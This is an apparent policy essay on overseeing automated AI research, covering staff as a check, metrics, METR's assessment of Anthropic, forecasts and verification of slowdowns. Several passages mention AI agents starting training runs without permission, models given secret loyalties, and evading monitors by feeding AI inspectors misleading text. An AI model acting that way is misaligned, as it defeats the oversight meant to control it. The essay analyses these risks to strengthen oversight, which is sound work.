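An executive's decision has no effect unless other people carry it out. Researchers and engineers can decline to work on a project, resign, or tell a board, a regulator or a journalist about it. They do not need a law to be able to do this, although laws can protect them when they do.

The strongest example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Fortune (2025) attributes the decision to the board's concerns about Altman's leadership and communication, particularly on AI safety. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week. The board was supposed to provide oversight and had the legal authority to remove him, but the staff could defeat its decision because it couldn't run the company without them.

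Resignations have had less effect. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) named eight more people who left afterwards, including a cofounder. The public learned from these departures that something might be wrong, but OpenAI replaced the staff and continued to release models. Resignations over safety may also make later objections less likely, because the staff who remain are on average less worried.

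Staff may have more influence when they act together than when they act alone. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Nolan reports that some in the industry saw the companies' pauses as a direct result of the letter, though both companies attributed them to security incidents.

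Automation could remove this check by reducing the number of people whose cooperation a company needs. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes this argument about seizing political power, which has always required many soldiers and officials to obey. It also applies to a company that wants to hide a dangerous result or give its model a secret loyalty. Dozens of people might notice today, but perhaps only a handful would know if AI agents wrote the code, ran the tests and drafted the incident reports.

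Suppose each person who knows about a serious problem has the same small chance $p$ of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ people reports it is $1-(1-p)^n$.

| People who know | If each has a 1% chance of reporting | If each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |

Real colleagues don't decide independently whether to report, because they hold shares in the same company and take cues from one another. All 200 may stay silent, or one person who speaks up may encourage others. But having fewer people usually lowers the chance that anyone reports.

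Even if few employees have ever used this power, automation could remove most of the check it provides. The right-hand column assumes a weaker check for this reason, and cutting the number of people from 200 to 20 still removes almost nine tenths of it. The number of known cases probably also understates the check's value, because managers who expect staff to object may never propose the worst ideas, and nobody records a plan that an executive dropped for fear of a leak.

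A better reply is that companies could choose to keep the check. Cheaper research might lead them to hire more people to direct and review it, and AI agents could look for wrongdoing and report it. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. That could stop a rogue employee, but it would be much less reliable against the company's leaders. They could use a different model or train the refusal out of this one, which is easier than changing an employee's conscience.

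Staff may lose the power to threaten to leave sooner than the power to report problems. The threat works only while they are hard to replace, so it weakens as agents take over their jobs, whereas reporting a problem takes only one person who has seen it. A company that no longer needed most of its researchers could therefore preserve much of the check that staff provide by continuing to show some of them what its agents were doing.

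### How well the law protects people who speak up

Employees who report a problem risk their jobs, their shares and perhaps a lawsuit. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists revealed it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired that year, had sent the board a memo about weak security. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* repeats Aschenbrenner's account that he was told the memo was the reason for "a firing and not a warning". OpenAI disputed that the memo led to his dismissal.

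SB 53 protects some AI workers in California who report dangers or lawbreaking. A frontier developer may not punish employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents for telling the authorities, or certain people inside the company, that its work poses a catastrophic danger or that it has broken the law. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report. An engineer who discovers a problem outside their own job might not be protected. In the EU, general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but much of what worries researchers is not illegal.

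In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

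Outsiders can't tell which side is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what information the three shared. A company needs to protect its secrets, including details that would help an attacker. But the three researchers feared that the dismissals had already discouraged others from speaking freely. The dismissals could have that effect even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because an employee who doesn't know what is safe to tell an evaluator will probably say less.

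SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators among the people employees may safely report to. The companies now hiring auditors under the Accord could close this gap themselves by promising in employment contracts that staff may answer an auditor's questions about safety. The auditor, who would be bound to secrecy, could then decide what is too sensitive to publish.

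## Measuring how fast the human share is falling

An auditor who can question a company's staff freely still has to decide what to ask. It matters more for oversight whether people still understand and control enough of what is going on than what share of the work AI does. The share is a poor thing to ask about because the answer depends on whether you count lines of code, hours or decisions. The human share can also fall while people work as hard as ever, if AI adds a lot of new work.

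### What to measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March 2026, separates four quantities:

- oversight demand, which is how much oversight the work needs;
- oversight capacity, which is the expertise, time and tools available for it;
- oversight achieved, which is how much actually takes place;
- the oversight gap, which is demand minus what is achieved.

Capacity and achievement can differ a lot. Two companies that each employ 50 expert reviewers have the same capacity, but the gap is much larger at the one whose reviewers approve changes unread than at the one whose reviewers read everything.

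Automation can widen or narrow the gap between the oversight AI development needs and the oversight it gets. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them more closely than human staff would accept. Agents can also take over routine work, which gives people more time to check results. But they produce more work that needs checking, and if progress speeds up, each decision to build the next model carries higher stakes.

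Nobody can measure the gap directly, so Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics that each capture part of it. Five seem most useful here.

| Metric | What it can show | Who could collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Whether people have moved from doing research to directing and checking agents | The company, with software that classifies what is on the screen | It misses thinking away from the screen, and how carefully someone reads |
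| Headcount by team and seniority | How many people are left to notice a problem | The company, or outsiders using LinkedIn | It also follows funding and the job market |
| Capital share of research spending | Whether money is moving from staff to compute | The company's accountants, reporting to government in confidence | It changes with chip prices and the size of training runs |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI supplies analysis, recommends or in effect decides | The company, with a short survey at each sign-off | Approvers may play down AI's part |
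| Defects that escape review | How well oversight works in practice | The company, using random samples of AI output | It counts only the defects that someone finds |

The capital share is compute spending divided by all research and development spending. Suppose a company spends $4 billion on compute and $1 billion on everything else, so its capital share is 80%. If chip prices rise by half and it buys the same number of chips, the share becomes

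$$\frac{6}{6+1}\approx 86\%$$

although AI has taken over nothing.

Headcount can mislead in the opposite direction. As long as some tasks still need people, AI makes the people who do them more valuable, so a company may keep hiring until shortly before it could do without them.

Records of how researchers spend their time would also help settle how easily coding can substitute for other research work. In Kwa's model, if the elasticity of substitution is near 1, researchers would spend about the same share of their time on coding as before AI. A much lower share would mean that other work is limiting their progress.

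Escaped defects come closest to measuring the gap, but a company should report their number as well as their rate. If AI-written changes rise from 1,000 a month with 2% faulty to 5,000 with 1% faulty, the rate halves but the number of faulty changes rises from 20 to 50. Comparing changes that people reviewed with changes they didn't can also mislead, because companies probably send people the hardest ones, which could make human review look useless even where it helps most. Assigning some changes to human review at random would fix this.

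Most of these metrics lag behind events, and they may barely move at the most important moment. By Amdahl's law, people who did only the last 5% of the work could still limit the speed of the whole process. Automating that 5% would remove the limit, but it would appear on a chart as another small change.

Companies would also be reporting on themselves, and might understate automation to avoid regulation. An auditor could check the figures against how the company uses its compute. If a company reported little automation while its own AI agents used a fast-growing share of its chips, the auditor would have reason to question the report.

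### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside measurement of a frontier company so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use between 12 August and 29 October. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

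Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models themselves, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

METR compared how fast scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

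| Analysis | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions about how hard the tasks are. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

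Unreleased models substantially affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results from public models alone could reflect a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The newer internal models make that explanation much less plausible. Anyone who tracks only product launches would therefore notice an acceleration late.

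AP (2026) described the finding as showing that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's narrower claim concerns well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the gains extend to messier work.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks other factors besides AI played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the part due to AI is

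$$1+0.8\times(1.9-1)\approx 1.7$$

so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With the all-developer figure of 1.4, the same calculation gives only 1.3.

The 80% is subjective, and Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but researchers saw "signs of life".

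The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that coding agents may have had little to do with Anthropic's speedup. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same one-off gain a year later.

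This fits METR's view of late 2025, and the public evidence can't rule it out for 2026. Another year of scores would help to decide between the two explanations, because Anthropic's pace should settle at its new level after a one-off gain but keep rising if help from AI is growing.

Outsiders can't look for the answer in METR's evidence, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and, METR reports, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Even the full evidence might not be enough to answer the question, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's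 researchers were uncertain about it too.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

### What Anthropic's risk reports left out

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. Brinsa describes a private version that was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

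The wording mattered because a doubling is also part of Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

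METR had similar complaints about Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey was too small and too crudely worded to support that conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In both cases, an outsider who saw only the published summary could have accepted a sound conclusion without learning how weak the evidence was or how close it came to the threshold.

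### Why trials and surveys have become less reliable

A controlled trial would normally be the best way to measure how much AI helps. In early 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly assigned whether developers could use AI for each task, and AI made the work slower. METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new developers (15% less to 9% more).

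METR (2026) doesn't trust these results, mainly because more developers now refuse to take part if they have to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

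A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and does nothing for the rest, which are equally long. The true saving is 25%. If the developer holds back 30% of all tasks, all of them ones where AI helps, the trial finds a saving of only

$$1-\frac{0.2\times0.5+0.5\times1}{0.7}\approx 14\%$$

As AI becomes more useful, such a trial will miss more of its benefit. METR could randomly assign each person to work with or without AI throughout, but even more people might refuse. A company could avoid the problem by giving randomly chosen teams a larger AI budget instead of taking AI away from others.

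Surveys cost less, and participants don't have to give anything up. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question. Speed can increase more than value because people can do many more small jobs without adding proportionally to the value of their work.

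Even the value figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could see public results for only two and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about past exaggeration, gave the lowest answers of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was also far from random.

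Companies' own surveys are harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for publishing a fourfold productivity gain without making clear what the figure meant or how much the company believed it. Anthropic staff, voting with emoji in informal polls this October, said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average.

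That number looks incompatible with a company whose models improve about twice as fast. Part of the difference is compute. In the formula that Kwa borrowed, progress grows with labour to the power 0.55, so even a true twelvefold gain in labour would raise the pace only $12^{0.55}\approx3.9$ times without more compute. Kwa's own estimate of 2.5 would give

$$2.5^{0.55}\approx 1.7$$

which matches the estimate from METR's benchmark analysis. The agreement is encouraging, since one figure started from lines of code and the other from test scores. But Kwa's estimate is for an earlier part of the year, and the exponent is itself a guess.

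To get better answers, METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, surveying more people, and asking managers what their teams achieve. Asking the same people again each year would also show whether their predictions came true.

### The inputs compared

The table lists the best available indicator for each human input. Directions refer to the human share, except where the table gives an amount.

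| Input | Best indicator | Recent direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Human-written share of pre-training tokens | Falling at some developers, where 30–45% is now synthetic, but still 100% for MAI-Thinking-1 | Moderate, because few developers publish it |
| Labels | Share of preference labels that people give | Falling since AI raters appeared | Weak, with no published shares |
| Expert tasks | Paid expert hours for each new skill a model learns | Total spending on experts is rising, share unknown | Moderate for spending, weak for the share |
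| Coding | Share of merged code that people write | Falling fast, to below 20% at Anthropic by May 2026 | Strong for lines of code, weak for their value |
| Review | Escaped defects, with the share of changes a person read | Falling per line of code in open-source projects | Moderate for open source, weak for frontier companies |
| Research judgement | Blind comparisons of people's and models' choices, followed by experiments | Falling on tasks with a score, little change on open-ended ones | Weak, from small and conflicting tests |
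| Evaluation | Expert hours for each new test, by stage | Falling for writing and scoring, little change for design | Weak, mostly single examples |
| Chips | Hours of human work per unit of new compute | Probably falling slowly, though total construction is growing | Weak for labour, strong for the growth in chips |
| Decisions | Share of major decisions that adopt an AI recommendation unchanged | People still decide, but AI prepares more of the evidence | Weak, mostly companies' own accounts |

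The evidence is strongest for coding because software already records who changed each line. Decisions matter more for oversight but leave much less of a record. A survey at each sign-off would take a few minutes, and outsiders would probably learn more from it than from another chart of AI-written code.

The human share of development can fall even while spending on experts rises. If a company bought twice as many expert hours while its agents did ten times as much work, the human share would fall sharply. An input can also remain essential while its share falls, as human-written text does when developers rephrase it many times.

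### Forecasts of full automation

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that there was about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human involvement.

METR's assessment led some forecasters to choose earlier dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, defined roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. Before the assessment, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected this soonest, gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Now all the update's forecasters think it will probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin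 Todd in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

These forecasts rely on uncertain figures. Lifland and colleagues put the current speed-up from AI at 1.7 times, an estimate that depends on both METR's 1.9 and its 80%. Todd's extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to automate as the ones AI already leads, but companies probably handed AI the easiest work first.

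Full automation also wouldn't guarantee runaway progress. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects full automation considerably sooner, but is only moderately more confident than before that AI would then keep accelerating to superintelligence. A twofold speed-up without a serious compute shortage counts against the view that a shortage would stop the acceleration early, but it doesn't show that compute will still be sufficient at ten times the old pace.

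Ramez Naam's doubts concern the measurements themselves, since METR-style task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure. If that gap is real but stays constant, it changes the dates less than one might expect. At the current rate, with the length doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold difference amounts to a delay of

$$3.6\times\log_2 33\approx 18\ \text{months}$$

AI might improve more slowly at real work than on clean test tasks. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, the delay between doing well on tests and doing well at real work gets longer as test scores improve, and no fixed correction to the forecasts will work. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume it will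 lead to superintelligence, and they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability.

The argument about organisations seems weaker for AI companies than for hospitals or schools, because AI companies build the tools, use them first and have a strong incentive to reorganise around them. The argument about open-ended work is stronger, because AI's clearest successes in research came on tasks with a score to aim at, and in InnovationEval even having a score wasn't enough for AI to succeed.

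Repeating the same open-ended tests on each new generation of models would show whether the gap is growing. Experts could set new research questions every few months and grade the results without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them. If AI papers began to pass as often as human ones, the 2027 forecasts would look much more plausible. There may not be time for many rounds, though. If the earliest forecasts are right, a company that starts an annual survey of its researchers in January will get only one or two sets of answers before it could do without those researchers.

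## Choosing and combining oversight points

If companies could automate most of their research within a year or two, governments don't have time to try every kind of oversight and keep what works. They have to choose a few oversight points now, even though each has weaknesses. A government, an auditor or a company's board can make the choice in six steps:

1. **Name the harm and the overseer.** Guards and passwords help prevent the theft of a model, but they don't show who is doing the research. A regulator also has powers that an auditor lacks.
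2. **List the inputs the developer can't do without.** The list should cover the activity that could cause the harm, not AI development in general.
3. **Score each input for control.** The scores should reflect whether anyone can see, measure and withhold the input, how long a replacement would take, and who has the authority to act.
4. **Look for the cheapest way round.** It helps to imagine a developer that obeys the exact wording of a rule but wants to carry on as before.
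5. **Combine a physical control with a source of information and a decision-maker.** Without all three, the overseer may see a problem but be unable to stop it, or be able to stop the work but have no idea when to do so.
6. **Set a date or an indicator for review.** A control that works today may stop working as algorithms improve or developers change suppliers.

### Getting notice before AI takes over the research

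Suppose the US Commerce Department, as overseer, wants three months' notice before a company lets AI lead more than half of its research, so that it has time to prepare. In August, Claude was already leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development, meaning it did most of the work while a person supervised.

To automate research, a developer needs a capable model, tasks to train it on, and enough chips to run the agents and their experiments. The table scores three possible oversight points from 0 (no use) to 3 (strong). Developers can do without outside evaluation, but the table includes it because evaluators can supply information. The scores are illustrative, and a reasonable person could change several by a point.

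| Illustrative scores | Expert data vendors | Outside evaluation | Large data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer needs it to automate research | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| It shows how much research AI leads | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Someone can withhold it quickly | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| A replacement would take over a year | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The government has legal power to use it | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 10 |

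Data centres have by far the highest total, but they score zero on revealing the one thing the government wants to know. The lowest score in a column matters more than the total, because the power to cut off a company's chips doesn't help an official who never learns of a reason to use it.

Each of the three is also easy to bypass. A developer can avoid the data vendors by making its own tasks. Toner and colleagues describe an employee of a frontier company who was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments.

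The easiest way to get around a data centre control is to move existing chips from other work to research. A company that runs research agents on 20% of its chips could raise that to 40% by serving fewer customers. This would double its automated research without buying a chip, and a register of data centres would show no change.

An outside evaluator can learn much more about the research itself, as METR did at Anthropic. But the company can refuse to answer questions, and can have a person nominally approve everything. If a rule counted research as automated only when no person had approved it, one employee could approve 500 experiments in an eight-hour day, spending less than a minute on each, and the company could report that none of its research was automated.

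Critics of required human steps often argue that the steps turn into formalities. This is a good reason not to rely on signatures as the measure. The rule should count the work that agents lead, regardless of who signs for it, and the evaluator should test whether the approvers understand the work and ever reject it.

Combining data centres with outside evaluation fixes most of the weaknesses. Taking the better score in each row gives the pair 3, 2, 3, 3 and 1, assuming the two work together. For example, cloud companies might report that a developer uses 500,000 chips, while the developer tells the evaluator that it uses 250,000 to serve customers, 150,000 for training and 60,000 for research agents and their experiments. The evaluator could then ask about the missing 40,000. The evaluator might also learn from these accounts that an agent had started a training run without permission, which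 *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* includes among the things developers should be able to detect.

Pairing data centres with the vendors would add much less, raising the information score only from 0 to 1, because developers keep much of their research in-house.

The pair now scores lowest on legal power. Congress would have to give the Commerce Department the right to demand the figures and to withhold new computing capacity from a company that refused. The department would then be the decision-maker the pair lacks.

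The government also has to decide when the evaluator should raise the alarm. If the share of research that AI leads grows by $g$ percentage points a month, the government wants $n$ months' notice and measurement takes $d$ months, then

$$\text{alarm level}=50-g\,(n+d)$$

If Claude leads half of Anthropic's research by June 2027, roughly as Benjamin Todd's extrapolation suggests, its share is rising by 2.4 points a month. If measurement takes 2.5 months, about as long as METR spent at Anthropic, the alarm level is

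$$50-2.4\times(3+2.5)\approx 37\%$$

At that rate, Anthropic would reach the alarm level around the end of December. If the share grew twice as fast, the alarm level would be 24%, which Anthropic had already passed in August. Annual audits would be far too infrequent, because the share could be 26% one August and well over half the next.

Faster measurement would allow a higher alarm level, with fewer false alarms. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends placing government staff inside frontier companies. If this cut the measurement delay to two weeks, the alarm level could rise to about 42%.

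The government should review the arrangement at least every six months. It should also do so whenever a developer moves its research to chips it owns, because no cloud company could then count or withhold those chips.

### What current proposals would observe

The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US non-profit, describes broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like". Current proposals differ a lot. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal system for tracking progress, while Anthropic wants the option of a coordinated slowdown. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for IST, considers which kinds of development call for stronger safeguards. The British government is seeking an international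 agreement that it calls the Manchester Compact.

| Proposal | What someone must observe | Who observes it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required tracking (OpenAI) | Progress towards recursive self-improvement, and models that companies use internally | Assessors certified by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | CAISI informs policymakers |
| Coordinated slowdown (Anthropic) | Whether all frontier developers have really slowed or stopped | The developers, through a system that doesn't exist yet | The slowdown lasts until agreed conditions end it |
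| Risk thresholds (Jackson) | Whether routine AI development has become recursive self-improvement | Not settled | Stronger safeguards |
| Best practice (AISI) | How developers manage risks during development | Developers, working with AISI | Better practice, and perhaps formal standards later |
| US bills to ban superintelligence or recursive self-improvement | Whether a system or a way of developing it is forbidden | Not settled, possibly a new federal department | The developer must stop |
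| Manchester Compact (Britain) | Human oversight, risks and incidents | Independent checkers, not yet named | Not settled |

OpenAI's proposal would provide information about frontier models but give nobody the power to stop their development or release. Developers would share their measurements with CAISI, and certified assessors would check them periodically. CAISI would also test the most capable models before release, but could only recommend changes. If CAISI ran out of time or staff, the developer could release the model without penalty, so a government that underfunded CAISI could lose its chance to examine a model. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, which is less than Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a day.

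IST (2026) objects that the duties in OpenAI's plan have unstated prerequisites and must be carried out in sequence. For example, companies can't publish comparable reports until someone has decided how to count AI-led research. CAISI would therefore need to settle the method, then certify people to use it, and only then enforce the duty to report.

OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to track their progress publicly. Fist and colleagues also want companies to publish figures on their progress, but would legally require only information about how they manage risk. Toner and colleagues caution that, although former officials at their workshop spoke well of companies' willingness to share information informally, a legal duty could give company lawyers more say over what to share. A fixed list of indicators could also go out of date.

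But companies that disclose voluntarily have often withheld the most useful information, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show. A better law would require companies to answer an assessor's questions instead of filling in a fixed form. The detailed answers could go to the government in confidence, with a summary for the public, as Toner and colleagues also suggest.

Fist and colleagues describe two bills in Congress that would require some reporting. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would regularly send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that have shown, "when unprompted", that they can materially speed up or automate AI research. Read literally, that wording could exclude the most common case,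 in which a company tells its agents to do the research.

Thresholds are needed so that reports lead to a decision. Jackson asks how to distinguish routine development from recursive self-improvement, which is hard because the change is likely to be gradual. Fist and colleagues give examples of thresholds that are easier to recognise, such as a model finding an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute from the riskiest automated research to safety research, defences or wider use of existing models.

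This plan takes account of what happened when OpenAI restricted Astra and researchers moved most of the freed compute to other models. If compute will move anyway, it makes sense to decide in advance where it should go. The plan's weakness is that an overseer may struggle to tell safety research from other research, because a better way to train a model to follow instructions also makes the model more useful.

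AISI relies on persuasion. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it notes that risks now emerge during development itself, but says it isn't seeking to impose requirements. Its practices may later inform formal standards. AISI's primer on automated research covers what developers could do and what evidence would help governments and the public keep track of it. This work could supply the measurements that other proposals need, but a developer that ignored it would face no penalty.

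### Verifying a slowdown

Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It points out that such a deal needs several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree on what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes. Anthropic doesn't propose answers to these questions or identify who would make the decisions.

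Checking that others have stopped is also hard. Anthropic compares the problem to arms control and notes that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Developers also use the same chips for harmless work, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but countries took decades to build the methods and trust for such agreements.

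Fist and colleagues describe four kinds of technology that could help:

- **Power meters** in a data centre record patterns of electricity use, which differ between training a model and running one.
- **Secure chips** confirm what software they are running without revealing its contents.
- **Spot checks** repeat a small sample of the work that the developer declared.
- **AI inspectors** examine confidential records, report only whether anyone has broken the agreement, and then erase what they have read.

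None of these monitoring methods is ready, and by one optimistic count barely 50 people worldwide work on them. A developer could hide work from spot checks, make training look like ordinary model use on a power meter, or feed an AI inspector text designed to mislead it.

A slowdown aimed only at automated research would be harder to verify than a complete stop. Research agents and agents that serve customers both run trained models, so their electricity use might look much the same. To tell them apart, inspectors would need to see what the agents were working on. Fist and colleagues warn that without better technology, "pacing" AI development could become a euphemism for pausing it, because governments could check only crude measures such as shutting down data centres.

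This is also where the worry about displacement is strongest. If the leading companies slow down alone, rivals can catch up. If the leaders are $L$ months ahead and stop for $T$ months, while rivals continue at a share $r$ of their usual pace, then

$$\text{remaining lead}=L-rT$$

On private benchmarks, open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, trail closed models by about nine months. If open-weight developers kept up their current pace, a six-month pause by the closed-model developers would reduce the lead to three months, and a year's pause would put the closed-model developers three months behind. If open-weight developers relied so heavily on the leaders' ideas and outputs that the pause halved their pace, the leaders would still be three months ahead after a year. Nobody knows how much a pause would slow rivals, but a long pause by one country clearly carries a risk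 of falling behind that a short one doesn't.

The objection is much weaker against a duty to give notice, which doesn't require anyone to stop. Developers also can't easily move abroad to avoid it, because they depend on large data centres that are mostly in the United States and take years to replace. But they could rent chips elsewhere, so the duty should apply to a company's research wherever its agents run. The EU's AI Act may not apply that broadly.

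In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wants safety rules to cover only the handful of companies with the most capable systems. This would spare small developers but leave out companies that reach the same capabilities months later. The government could use those months to prepare, and before they run out it should check whether the rules need to cover more companies.

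### Bans and international principles

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, but neither ban is law.

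A ban makes clear what happens after a violation is found, but someone has to recognise the violation in time. If the law bans systems with a certain trait, evidence of the trait may appear only after a developer has built the system. A ban on recursive self-improvement could apply earlier, because it concerns how a company does its research. But it would have to define how much human involvement is enough, and a company could respond by keeping a few people just to sign approvals. The notice system in the example above would provide much of the information needed to enforce such a ban.

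An American ban would also not stop developers elsewhere, which is one reason to seek an international agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek the Manchester Compact. The plan covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

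The G20 includes the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. But Taiwan, home to TSMC, is not a member, and the Netherlands, home to ASML, is represented mainly through the EU. A compact that relied on chips for enforcement would also need cooperation from Taiwan and the Netherlands. Britain's proposal is otherwise too general to score, because it doesn't yet specify who would check compliance or what they could do about a breach. An early version could require only that each country name an official to receive notices of automated research and share them with the other countries.

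### Who controls the controllers

Anyone who can stop AI development can also misuse that power. A government could withhold chips from a company that criticised it, or let a favoured company continue while its competitors waited. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, outsiders couldn't tell whether the department had applied a consistent standard. Cloud companies that train their own models would be similarly tempted to cut off a competitor.

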